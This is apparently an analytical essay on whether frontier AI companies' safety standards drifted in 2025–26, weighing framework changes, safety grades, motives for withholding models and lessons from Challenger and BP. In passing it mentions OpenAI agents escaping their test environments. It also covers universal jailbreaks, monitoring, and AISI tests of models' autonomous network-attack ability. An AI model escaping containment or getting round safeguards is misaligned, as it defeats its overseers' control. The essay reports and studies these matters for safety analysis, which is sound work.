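xAI was slower still. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a final one within three months, but it finished only in August. It released Grok 4 in July without a model card, which followed the next month. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but at launch the public could not see the results. In 2026 xAI failed for the first time to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. The reviewers found no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds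 to a decision about release, which fits the way it had exempted Grok Code Fast 1 from its limit on dishonesty.

At Anthropic the trend was mostly toward more disclosure. The new risk reports explain decisions that the company used to make privately. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report, which makes versions easier to compare. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees.

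The rule that lets Anthropic limit complete reports to as few as 200 employees loosened its standards. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share across a growing company. But it had counted on its staff to object if the public version concealed too much, and fewer of them can now compare the two versions.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The institute's Summer 2026 index is the broadest attempt to score these practices. It covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. The institute collected public evidence up to June 3 and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

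| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Score out of 4.3 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |

According to the summary, the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause, and called this a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute's more detailed discussion attributes the second phrase to one reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic, and the criticism of the other three companies to a single reviewer. The facts behind the criticism are largely documented, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is less clear than the summary suggests that the panel shared the verdict on the whole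 industry.

The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and Axios noted that several of the panel's members share its concerns. They include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has given some of the starkest public warnings about AI. Another member, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the advocacy group whose Nathan Calvin rejected OpenAI's reading of its framework. However, panel member Robert Trager also works at GovAI, which published the more favourable assessment of Anthropic's rewrite. The French company Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can build in their own controls.

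A panel with these views may grade harshly, but that affects the grades themselves more than the changes between editions. Those changes also need careful interpretation, because the institute added two indicators and one reviewer between the editions, and OpenAI's score of 2.28 is so close to a C+ that the institute's own text gives it that grade in one place. The index also depends mostly on what companies choose to disclose, so it cannot measure how well they protect their model weights.

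Anthropic's overall grade did not fall after it removed the pause commitment, and its safety framework still received the highest mark of the nine. The reviewers who condemned the retreat therefore still thought the remaining framework was better than any competitor's. A company can lower its own standard and still be ahead of the others, and the grades show only that Anthropic was ahead.

### The loosenings beside the escalations

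Set side by side, the changes differ sharply from one kind of standard to another:

| Kind of standard | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in force | ASL-3 security narrowed (May 2025); disputed omission for GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026); bans on military use reversed (2024–26) | ASL-3 for Opus 4 (May 2025); High safeguards for biology (July 2025) and cyberattack (February 2026); Fable 5 classifiers (June 2026); wider monitoring at OpenAI (after July 2026) |
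| Promises about the future | OpenAI's clause on rivals (April 2025); Anthropic's pause commitment and higher tiers (February 2026); pause pledges at Google DeepMind and Meta (by June 2026) | Anthropic's promise to try to match rivals' better safeguards (February 2026) and its 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research (November 2026) |
| Testing | Persuasion and most fine-tuned models dropped, and shorter tests reported, at OpenAI (April 2025); Anthropic's burden of proof reversed for AI research (February 2026) | Anthropic's review before internal use (February 2026) and automated search for jailbreaks (October 2026) |
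| Disclosure | Late documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 (2025); fewer Anthropic staff see full risk reports (July 2026) | Anthropic's risk reports (from February 2026) and embedded evaluators (autumn 2026); OpenAI's published test thresholds (September 2026) |

The companies greatly strengthened their safeguards against misuse of released models, especially for biological weapons and later for cyberattacks. The greatest loosening was in their promises about what they would do if a future model became too dangerous to continue with. Testing and disclosure improved at some companies and worsened at others. For example, Anthropic publishes more than it did, while xAI became less willing to answer questions.

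Several of the loosenings also came shortly before the rule would have mattered. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it. It clarified its research threshold five days before announcing a model that its staff said had quadrupled their productivity. OpenAI reinterpreted its rule on internal safeguards in the document announcing the designation that seemed to trigger them. This timing could be innocent, because people study a rule most closely, and so find its faults, when they are about to use it. But such study would also reveal rules that were too weak, and in these three cases the company chose the less demanding option.

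Anthropic's caution came to depend less on rules and more on discretion over the period. In 2025 it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because its policy required it to. In 2026 no rule required its two most expensive precautions, withholding Mythos Preview and delaying its next training run. Anthropic now writes only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments do not cover, though the November delay shows that it can act on such a statement.

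## What besides caution could explain these decisions?

A company's motives matter most when it takes a precaution that no rule requires. It might hold back a model because the model is dangerous, but it might also want attention, lack the computing power to serve the model, or prefer to sell to chosen customers. A law or a government may also leave it little choice.

### How costly signals reveal intentions

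Scholars of international relations study a similar problem. When a government makes a promise or a threat, others have to guess whether it is sincere, since a bluffer would use the same words. The usual answer is to look for costly signals, which are actions that reveal intentions because they would be too costly for someone without those intentions. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the idea to AI. It used four types of cost that the political scientist Quek had sorted in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) by when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on the sender keeping its word.

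| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Anthropic's public commitment to ASL-3 safeguards, which it could not drop without explaining itself |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does afterwards | More than 700,000 hours of computing that OpenAI spent looking for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 |
| Instalment costs | Over time, whatever it does afterwards | Revenue that Anthropic gave up in each week of the Mythos hold |
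| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Anthropic's early work on ASL-3 protections, which paid off when Opus 4 needed them |

The CSET researchers used Anthropic's decision to hold back the first version of Claude as an example of instalment costs, because the company gave up revenue that it did not expect to recoup.

Most real signals mix several types. A sender that signals in instalments can later stop, and Quek points out that it may therefore also need to tie its hands to be believed. Anthropic tied its hands on its weapons classifiers by writing the requirement into its policy, but it made no comparable promise about how long it would withhold Mythos.

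Quek also tested how large a cost must be to make a threat believable. In his experiments, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory, and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. The signal cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. For three of the four types of cost, a cost of 10 made the threat more believable than a cost of 0, but a cost of 2 did not. For the fourth type, reducible costs, even a small cost helped. The experiments measured what people find convincing, which may differ from what they should find convincing. Still, they suggest that small precautions do little for a company's credibility.

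*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two further limits for states, and both apply to companies too. A state may keep its word while it has little to gain from breaking it, then break it when it has more to gain. Its intentions may also change. Anthropic's pause commitment illustrates the first limit. The company was worth about $4 billion when it made the commitment in 2023, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. By April 2026 it was worth about $380 billion, according to *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026). A pause would have cost far more by then, and Anthropic had already withdrawn the commitment.

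### Did Anthropic exaggerate the danger for publicity?

OpenAI's Sam Altman has accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, but the security researcher Bruce Schneier was also sceptical. His *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* (2026) argued that many smaller models were just as capable. Anthropic had a reason to want attention, because it was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan thought withholding the model could benefit the company in the long run.

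If publicity was the main motive, one would expect Anthropic to have advertised its precautions and overstated the danger, and outside testers to have found a less capable model than it described. The Mythos announcement did draw attention. But publicity explains the first Claude poorly, because Anthropic held it back in 2022 and did not explain why until it launched the product months later. It explains Opus 4 only partly, because Anthropic publicised the ASL-3 safeguards, but customers notice classifiers mainly when they block something.

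The best evidence on the danger comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no model to sell. In AISI's April evaluation, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", focuses on industrial control systems.

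| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Average steps out of 32 | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | 16 | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | 22 | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | Not stated | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not stated | Never |

Anthropic did not invent the danger. Schneier's claim about smaller models also looks wrong for long attacks, since even Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best, never finished one. Smaller models may still be as good at finding individual flaws, which these simulations do not test separately. The tests are also limited because the simulated networks had no active defenders, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and they started with access to the network.

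OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the general public, although its hacking results were close to those of Mythos Preview. It completed "The Last Ones" as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. The newer version did better, but with only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Mythos Preview also solved all six of the hacking tasks that AISI estimates would take an expert more than eight hours, and did so on every attempt with a tight limit on how much text it could process. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under the same limit, and the sixth every time without the limit.

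These results are consistent with a weaker version of the publicity charge. Mythos Preview was dangerous, but not uniquely so for long. If OpenAI could responsibly sell a model of similar ability, Anthropic may have been stricter than it needed to be, and the appeal of publicity may help explain why. Or OpenAI may have taken a risk that Anthropic was right to avoid. AISI's scores cannot settle this, because they measure what a model can do, not how well the public version's safeguards work. OpenAI also limited access to its models' full hacking abilities. Axios reported that it reserved unrestricted access for vetted security researchers and for government and corporate partners. Anthropic moved to a similar arrangement with Fable 5.

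The timing also favours Anthropic. AISI's April comparison did not include GPT-5.5, and Anthropic probably could not have known how that model would perform.

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), in October. A commentary in The State of AI argues that warning about AI had until then been easy for Anthropic and useful to its brand, whereas a prospectus is a legal statement to investors. If fear attracted investors, Anthropic would have had reason to use it in the prospectus. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that the company instead played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This counts against the idea that Anthropic alarms people to attract investors. It is hardly reassuring about safety, though, because a company that intends to make large sacrifices should want its future shareholders to know.

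### Did Anthropic have enough computing power?

A company that cannot afford to serve a model widely might say it is limiting the release out of caution. Smith's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Compute Needs Delay Release, 'Spud' Likely First* describes a leaked note in which Anthropic said Mythos was too expensive to run for a general release and had to become "much more efficient". The site labels the article as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence. But Axios reported that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, as one would expect if it were expensive to run. Anthropic has also been buying huge amounts of computing power. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a SpaceX filing that records an agreement worth $1.25 billion a month.

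If a shortage of chips explained the hold, it should have ended when Anthropic got more chips or made the model cheaper to run. That may well have happened during the same nine weeks in which it built the new classifiers, so we can't use the timing to test this explanation. The form of the restrictions is better evidence. A company short of chips can raise its prices or cap each customer's usage, so it has no need to choose customers by whether they do defensive security work, as Anthropic did in April. A shortage also does not explain why Fable 5 diverts questions about hacking and biology but answers equally long questions about history.

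A need to save on computing does not explain most of the other episodes. The classifiers on Opus 4 and the monitors on ChatGPT agent increased the computing those products needed. People run gpt-oss on their own machines, so OpenAI did not delay it to save on serving costs.

Only Anthropic knows how many chips it could have spared for Mythos in April. If it had too few to supply the model, it gave up little by withholding it, which would make the decision a weaker signal of caution even if the company was sincere.

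### Who gained from selective access?

Anthropic might also have withheld Mythos Preview to strengthen its business. In that case, it should have favoured valuable customers and kept the model from competitors. Project Glasswing did introduce some of the world's largest technology companies to the model before anyone else could buy it. But the launch partners included Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI products, and Anthropic subsidised the participants' use. Selective access also cannot explain the ASL-3 safeguards or OpenAI's biological safeguards, because those came with products on general sale.

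The commercial explanation better fits a safeguard that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June. The system card, as quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, describes measures that made the model less useful for work on frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building training systems. Users would not know when the measures were active. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It wanted to avoid speeding up developers who might not have equally good safeguards.

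Both critics of Anthropic and AI safety experts who usually side with it objected, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and made the intervention visible, so requests of this kind now go openly to Opus 4.8. The original safeguard would have reduced risk if Anthropic's rivals were careless, and it would have helped Anthropic commercially either way. Outside testing could not show which effect the company cared about more.

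Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, gives the most persuasive version of the commercial explanation. It accepts that Anthropic believes its own safety arguments and that the cautious release of Mythos may have been justified, but argues that the company's safety decisions keep turning out to be good for business. Another example is Anthropic's 30-day retention of customers' Fable 5 data, which helps security but also gives the company records of real work, some of the most valuable material for training better models. Anthropic said it would not train on the data, but it did not give the data to a third party or otherwise prevent itself from changing its mind, so its promise was not the kind of costly signal known as "tying hands".

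### Legal duties and government pressure

If companies took precautions to comply with the law, they should have started when the laws did and done no more than the laws required. Anthropic applied ASL-3 in May 2025, before the EU published its code of practice in July and California enacted SB 53 in September. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, and it was due to take effect in 2027. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent a week after the EU code appeared, too soon for the code to have prompted months of work on safeguards. But both companies knew regulation was coming and may have prepared for it.

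The penalties under SB 53 are too small to explain much. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026), so the company took in $1 million, the law's maximum fine, about every 16 minutes. SB 53 also holds developers to their own frameworks, and Anthropic's framework did not require the Mythos hold.

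Laws of this kind can even discourage precaution. A company that declares a model dangerous takes on duties that a regulator can enforce, as the dispute over OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex showed. Its lawyers might therefore prefer that it classify the model as below the threshold. Ordinary liability has the opposite effect, because the victims of a cyberattack might sue the company whose model made it possible. The risk of such lawsuits would have been a good commercial reason to withhold Mythos Preview, but only Anthropic knows how much weight its lawyers gave it.

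Direct government pressure explains some episodes almost completely. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, and the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so neither case is good evidence of a company's own caution. The case of Mythos Preview is less clear. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company worked closely with the administration on the release, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Officials may have influenced the decision to hold the model back, though working closely with them does not mean Anthropic was following their orders. The Commerce Department issued its order three days after Fable 5 went on sale, which suggests that Anthropic ended the hold on Mythos Preview without waiting for officials to be satisfied.

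### What the precautions cost

Safeguards cost a company sales when they get in the way of legitimate work. Fable 5's safeguards intervened in few sessions on average, but some users met them much more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%, dropping it from second place to 94th. A fall this large suggests that the testers counted questions diverted to Opus 4.8 as failures. A real user would have got Opus 4.8's answer to those questions, and so lost less than the fall in the score.

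A test of longer tasks gives a better idea of the practical loss. Fable 5 succeeded on 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those its safeguards diverted, or 22.0% overall. These figures imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%.

The safeguards became more intrusive after the government's order. Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 when the benchmark project BridgeMind retested it in July, according to the developer blog Rentier Digital. The safeguards had diverted nine of the 12 tasks, and BridgeMind scored each of those as zero. Anthropic had added the classifier responsible to get the model back on sale, so the diversions reflect government pressure as much as caution. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that customers who switch to Claude Opus 5 now have fewer cybersecurity requests diverted than with Fable 5.

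Even the original false alarms resulted partly from Anthropic's wish to release the model soon. Anthropic said it had set the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". A company that cared only about reducing false alarms could have delayed the release to refine the classifiers.

Few figures for computing are public, and only the companies know the full amounts. If chips rent for $2 to $5 an hour, the 700,000 chip-hours OpenAI used to search for jailbreaks cost $1.4 million to $3.5 million, a small sum for a company of its size. The monitoring that OpenAI extended after the Hugging Face break-in is a much heavier burden, at about a fifth of the computing used by the runs it covers.

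The largest cost was probably delayed revenue. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, and at that rate it took in about $5.7 billion over the nine weeks of the Mythos hold. If a general release would have raised that revenue by 5%, the hold cost about $280 million, and if by 20%, about $1.1 billion. These percentages are only illustrations, though Amodei has said that withholding the model hurt the company commercially. The true cost could be close to zero if Anthropic had no spare chips, because serving Mythos would have meant serving less of something else. Some customers may also have delayed their spending until June without reducing it.

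Even the higher estimate does not rule out a commercial motive. One per cent of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation was $3.8 billion, so a slightly better opinion among investors could have raised the company's value by more than the hold cost. Anthropic could not have counted on this, because investors might equally have worried about a company that would not sell its best product.

The six-week delay in training may hurt Anthropic more. How much depends on what the company does with the computing power in the meantime and how much of its lead it loses, and so far only Anthropic can estimate either.

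### Why mixed motives still leave some evidence

Most of these decisions probably came from both caution and self-interest. A precaution is evidence of care to the extent that a careful company is more likely to take it than a careless one. Every commercial benefit weakens that evidence, because it makes a careless company more likely to take the precaution too. The evidence disappears only if a careless company would have been just as likely to take the same precaution in the same way.

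Publicity alone is hard to believe as the explanation for Mythos Preview. A company interested only in publicity could have announced that its model was frighteningly good and then sold it, as technology companies usually do. It would have had little reason to spend a day checking whether the model was safe for its own staff to use, or to publish a list of errors in its training and security. It also would not have wanted safeguards on Fable 5 that made the model look worse than GPT-5.5 in a public comparison.

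But the commercial benefits limit how far outsiders can generalise from these decisions. Stratechery compares Anthropic to Apple, which presents decisions that serve its interests as good for its users, and is often right. Such a company can be trusted while its interests and principles agree. Anthropic would send a much stronger signal if it withheld a model that it had the chips to serve, without a government asking it to, while a rival was already selling an equally capable one.

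## Can a company tighten some rules while its standards drift overall?

Organisations have tightened a rule or improved one kind of safety shortly before a disaster. NASA put a formal restriction on shuttle launches six months before it lost Challenger in January 1986. BP lowered injury rates at its US refineries before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005. Neither step dealt with the danger that caused the accident.

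### How NASA waived its own launch constraint

The shuttle's solid rocket boosters came in segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas, with a backup ring behind each primary one. In June 1985 engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed. Gas had burned away 0.171 inches of it and 0.032 inches of the backup. The model NASA relied on had predicted erosion of at most 0.090 inches.

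In July Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a launch constraint on all later flights. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident quotes Marshall's definition of the term, which required NASA to resolve the problem before launching or have enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on that flight. On paper this was an escalation, because it allowed a known fault to ground the shuttle before the fault had hurt anyone.

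Mulloy also had the authority to waive the constraint, and he did so for six flights in a row. According to the Commission's hearing record, the reasons entered for the first waiver were that a leak test had confirmed the backup ring was in place and that rings had survived 0.125 inches of erosion in small-scale tests. NASA had just found deeper erosion than that, but managers blamed it on a leak test too weak to reveal a faulty seal. These were reasons to think the joint would survive damage, whereas the definition required reasons to think damage would not occur. In practice, the constraint had come to require only a discussion before launch. Mulloy testified that it meant presenting data to show that recent damage was "within our experience base".

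In the December before Challenger's last flight, Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, proposed to stop tracking the problem while it continued to look for a solution. Mulloy testified that he rejected the idea, but that staff had mistakenly marked the problem as closed, so it never came up at the flight review. The Commission found that the senior managers who approved the launch did not know about the constraint or the six waivers.

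The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, but the joint that failed was a field joint, between two segments of the booster. Thiokol had warned in August that field joints posed the greatest potential risk. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not applied the constraint to both joints, since the nozzle damage cast doubt on the analysis of both. He replied that erosion of a backup ring was new, whereas engineers had seen primary rings erode before and still seal.

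Two earlier attempts at tightening had also gone wrong. In 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, but managers at NASA and Thiokol kept counting on the backup ring. NASA also raised the pressure of the leak test to make sure the seals worked. The higher pressure blew more holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and the share of flights with nozzle seal problems rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%.

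The Commission concluded that NASA accepted growing risk because it "got away with it last time". If Vaughan is right that the managers were following NASA's rules, an AI company's standards could also drift even if it followed its own procedure for exceptions perfectly.

NASA's repeated waivers of its own constraint suggest judging an escalation by what the company does at the next few releases. Unlike NASA, Anthropic has kept its stricter rules in place, applying ASL-3 protections to later models of similar or greater ability. OpenAI's designation of GPT-5.3-Codex is closer to the NASA case, because OpenAI adopted the stricter label and, in the same document, interpreted its requirements narrowly.

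### What BP's injury rates concealed

After the Texas City explosion, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US secretary of state James Baker. The panel distinguished personal safety (preventing injuries such as falls) from process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions). BP had significantly improved its injury rates before the explosion, according to a panel statement quoted in Fox News' *Report Cites Unsafe Conditions at BP Refineries Before Deadly Texas City Explosion*. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken those improvements for a sign that process safety was acceptable, as Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal*. It found "toleration of serious deviations from safe operating practices" (quoted in Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions*) at all five US refineries.

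The mistake is easy to make because minor injuries happen often enough to count, while a badly maintained refinery may run for years without exploding. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged BP to adopt new safety indicators.

AI companies face a similar temptation to focus on what they can measure. They can count how many hours testers spend without finding a universal jailbreak, or what share of dangerous questions a classifier blocks. They have no comparable measure of how close automated research is to escaping their control, or of whether they would stop if they reached a threshold that required it. Their published figures could therefore improve while the risks that are hardest to measure grow. Since 2025, safeguards against misuse have improved most clearly, while promises about future models have weakened most.

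The comparison with BP is imperfect because the panel described neglect that may have been just as bad ten years earlier. Texas City is evidence that progress on one danger can hide another, but it is weaker evidence that BP's standards were falling. BP's gains were also in preventing harms much smaller than an explosion. The classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI guard against biological weapons, one of the worst dangers in the companies' frameworks, so they deserve more weight than a fall in BP's injury rate.

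### Why safety campaigns and drift occur together

The Danish safety researcher Rasmussen offered a general explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured people at work as moving around in a space with three boundaries: financial failure, unbearable workload and unsafe work. Managers push everyone away from financial failure by demanding efficiency, and workers move away from overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures lead toward the safety boundary, so although individual decisions vary almost at random, the overall pattern shifts toward danger.

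Safety campaigns push against drift, creating what Rasmussen calls a "counter gradient", but they work only while they continue. In this model, a drifting organisation may tighten its rules many times and lose the gains each time. Careful and drifting companies both adopt new safeguards, so adopting one is weak evidence against drift.

Rasmussen also expected that if engineers widened the gap between normal work and an accident, workers would tend to adapt until the gap was narrow again. Several layers of defence can make this harder to notice, because a breach of one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. He traced the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to decisions about design, cargo, passengers and scheduling. The people making them were each trying to be cost-effective, and none could see how the others' choices had weakened the ship's defences.

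AI companies rely on layers of defence too. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex with known universal jailbreaks partly because it expected other defences to catch attackers. That may have been correct, but if the people responsible for each layer relax it because they trust the others, a test of any single layer will miss most of the lost protection.

The model fits classifiers less well than campaigns, because a campaign depends on staff motivation, while a classifier screens every request regardless. A classifier should therefore weaken more slowly, though a company will still face pressure to narrow it or make it cheaper. Anthropic has done both with some of its classifiers, but it has also made them harder to break and tightened its rules for exempting customers.

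Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible and let people learn to work near it, rather than set very wide margins, which he expected to deteriorate unpredictably under pressure. This partly supports Anthropic's decision to replace a pause commitment it considered unworkable with regular risk reports. But the remedy requires someone to know where the boundary is, and Rasmussen warned that no control system performs better than its measurements.

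### Giving up production on ambiguous evidence

*How to design a safety organization* (Woods, 2012) gives reasons to take some escalations more seriously. Woods contributed to the investigation of the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, and congressional staff later asked him how to design a safety office that works. He describes a paradox in which investments in safety matter most when an organisation is least able to make them, because that is when pressure to produce is reducing its margins. The early signs of trouble are also always uncertain and easy to explain away.

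A resilient organisation therefore has to give up some production before it knows whether the danger is real. Researchers in Woods's field call this a sacrifice decision. A surgeon makes one by switching from keyhole surgery to a slower open operation because the view is unclear. Some sacrifices will prove unnecessary, and an organisation that has never made an unnecessary one is probably waiting for too much evidence.

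Slowing down on ambiguous evidence, with no incident to force the decision, is harder to reconcile with drift than slowing down after a failure. Woods writes that safety staff feel able to hold up production after a failure, but memories fade and the old pressures return. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) struggled to understand how NASA could have missed a trend so similar to the one before Challenger.

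By this standard, Anthropic and OpenAI showed the right kind of caution with Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, although neither gave up much production. Anthropic gave up more by withholding Mythos Preview, but it had fairly clear evidence of what the model could do. The six-week delay in training is the closest match, since Anthropic said no incident had prompted it. OpenAI's pauses after its agents escaped their test environments are the kind of response Woods expects to fade. A more informative test will be whether OpenAI still runs its expensive new monitoring after a few years without incidents.

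Woods also cares who makes these decisions. He wants a safety office to have its own money and leaders chosen from outside the normal chain of command, but also enough of a role in daily decisions to know how work is really done. He admits that these two requirements conflict. NASA met neither when it let Mulloy, who was responsible for getting the boosters ready to fly, waive his own constraint. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders, and management can reject its advice. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent but further from the daily work.

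### When safeguards improve and the safety margin shrinks

To see how the safety margin can shrink while safeguards improve, suppose that a company could score the safeguards a model has and those it needs on the same scale:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the safeguards | 2 | 3 |
| Strength required | 1 | 3 |
| Safety margin | 1 | 0 |

The company has made its safeguards 50% stronger but lost its entire margin. Its defenders can correctly say that the bar went up even though its critics are also right that safety went down. The margin shrinks whenever the requirement rises by more than the safeguards do, so a company whose models improve quickly must keep tightening its safeguards just to keep the same margin.

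The margin can also grow while the rules loosen. Suppose the safeguards then fell from 3 to 2 while the requirement fell from 3 to 1, perhaps because software companies had fixed the flaws a model could exploit, or because trials had shown a danger to be smaller than expected. The margin would rise from 0 to 1. Counting how many rules were loosened or tightened therefore can neither establish drift nor refute it.

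The margin is harder to calculate when the requirement is uncertain. If the requirement could be anything from 1 to 4, safeguards of 3 leave a margin between 2 and −1. A cautious company prepares for a requirement of 4. Anthropic's burden of proof for Opus 4 had much the same effect, while its current rule for automated research leaves less room for error.

NASA misjudged its safety margin even though it could measure both the damage and the tolerance in inches. Mulloy told the Commission that field joints had a safety factor of about two and a half, because rings had sealed in tests with 0.125 inches missing and the worst damage in flight was 0.053 inches. But earlier flight reviews had compared a predicted worst case of 0.090 inches with a test in which a ring sealed with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. The calculated margin had grown because of a new test and a more favourable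 comparison, although nobody had improved the seal. Neither calculation covered the possibility that a ring would fail to seal at all.

AI companies have no common unit for measuring safety standards. The measured strength of a safeguard depends on who attacks it and for how long. Claude Fable 5, for example, withstood a long bug bounty, but the UK AI Security Institute quickly made progress toward a universal jailbreak. Outsiders have even less evidence about how well the companies protect their model weights.

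The strength required is even harder to measure. Even the largest laboratory trial with novices was too small to settle how much AI models helped them, and METR could give only a wide range for how much AI progress has sped up at Anthropic. Even with precise figures for both, someone would have to work out how much blocking a given share of dangerous requests reduces the chance of a catastrophe. At best, outsiders can sometimes tell whether the margin is growing or shrinking, for example by having the same team spend the same time attacking each new model.

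### Could anything count against a charge of drift?

If critics treat loosening a rule as drift and tightening one as only a temporary push against it, no company decision can count against their theory, which is a serious objection to it. A critic who interprets every event this way is no longer making a claim about the evidence. Defenders can make the same mistake by describing every tightening as caution and every loosening as realism.

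Hindsight is another weakness. Woods acknowledges that signs of danger look strong and unambiguous once a failure has happened. People who write about accidents can forget this. For example, AIChE's *When Principles Erode* (2026) groups Challenger and Columbia with the Starliner capsule's troubled test flight in 2024–25, and describes drift as accumulating until failure became "inevitable". But the shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and a delay until warmer weather might well have saved the crew. NASA sent Starliner home empty because it was unsure that the thrusters were safe, which looks like the kind of sacrifice Woods recommends.

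Researchers also learn about drift mainly from organisations that had accidents, and an error from the night before the Challenger launch shows why this is a problem. Managers compared the temperatures of flights on which seals were damaged and saw no pattern, since damage had occurred at everything from 53°F to 75°F. They had left out the flights without damage. When the Commission included those, it found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. To find out how well drift predicts disaster, researchers would likewise need to study organisations that repeatedly granted waivers and never had an accident.

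The theory is therefore better at explaining a past failure than at estimating the chance of the next one. A critic can still make a testable claim about a particular company by naming the standard, the period and the result that would prove the claim wrong. Several observations would count heavily against a claim of overall drift:

- Outside testers with the same time and access find each new model harder to misuse than the last. Equal difficulty would not be enough, because a more capable model needs stronger safeguards.
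- The company resolves ambiguous test results in the stricter direction as often when this is expensive as when it is cheap.
- Someone other than the managers responsible for a release decides on exceptions to the rules, and refuses some of them.
- Safeguards that the company adopted after an incident are still at full strength years later, with no new incident to justify them.

So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have treated some ambiguous results more strictly than others. Anthropic was stricter about Opus 4's ability to help with weapons than about Opus 4.6's research ability, and OpenAI was stricter about GPT-5.3-Codex's ability to carry out cyberattacks than about its autonomy. At both companies, the stricter decision led to safeguards on a product the company could still sell. A critic would predict this, but four decisions are far too few to establish a pattern, and the evidence behind them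 differed.

No single observation on the list would establish whether a company's standards had drifted overall. But if most of the observations held true for several years, a critic who still alleged overall drift would need new evidence.

### Where the comparison with NASA and BP fails

The shuttle's seals had to do much the same job on every flight, but an AI company's safeguards have a harder job each time its models improve. NASA drifted by accepting more damage to the seals, while an AI company can lose its safety margin without relaxing anything. In this respect, the comparison understates the risk at AI companies.

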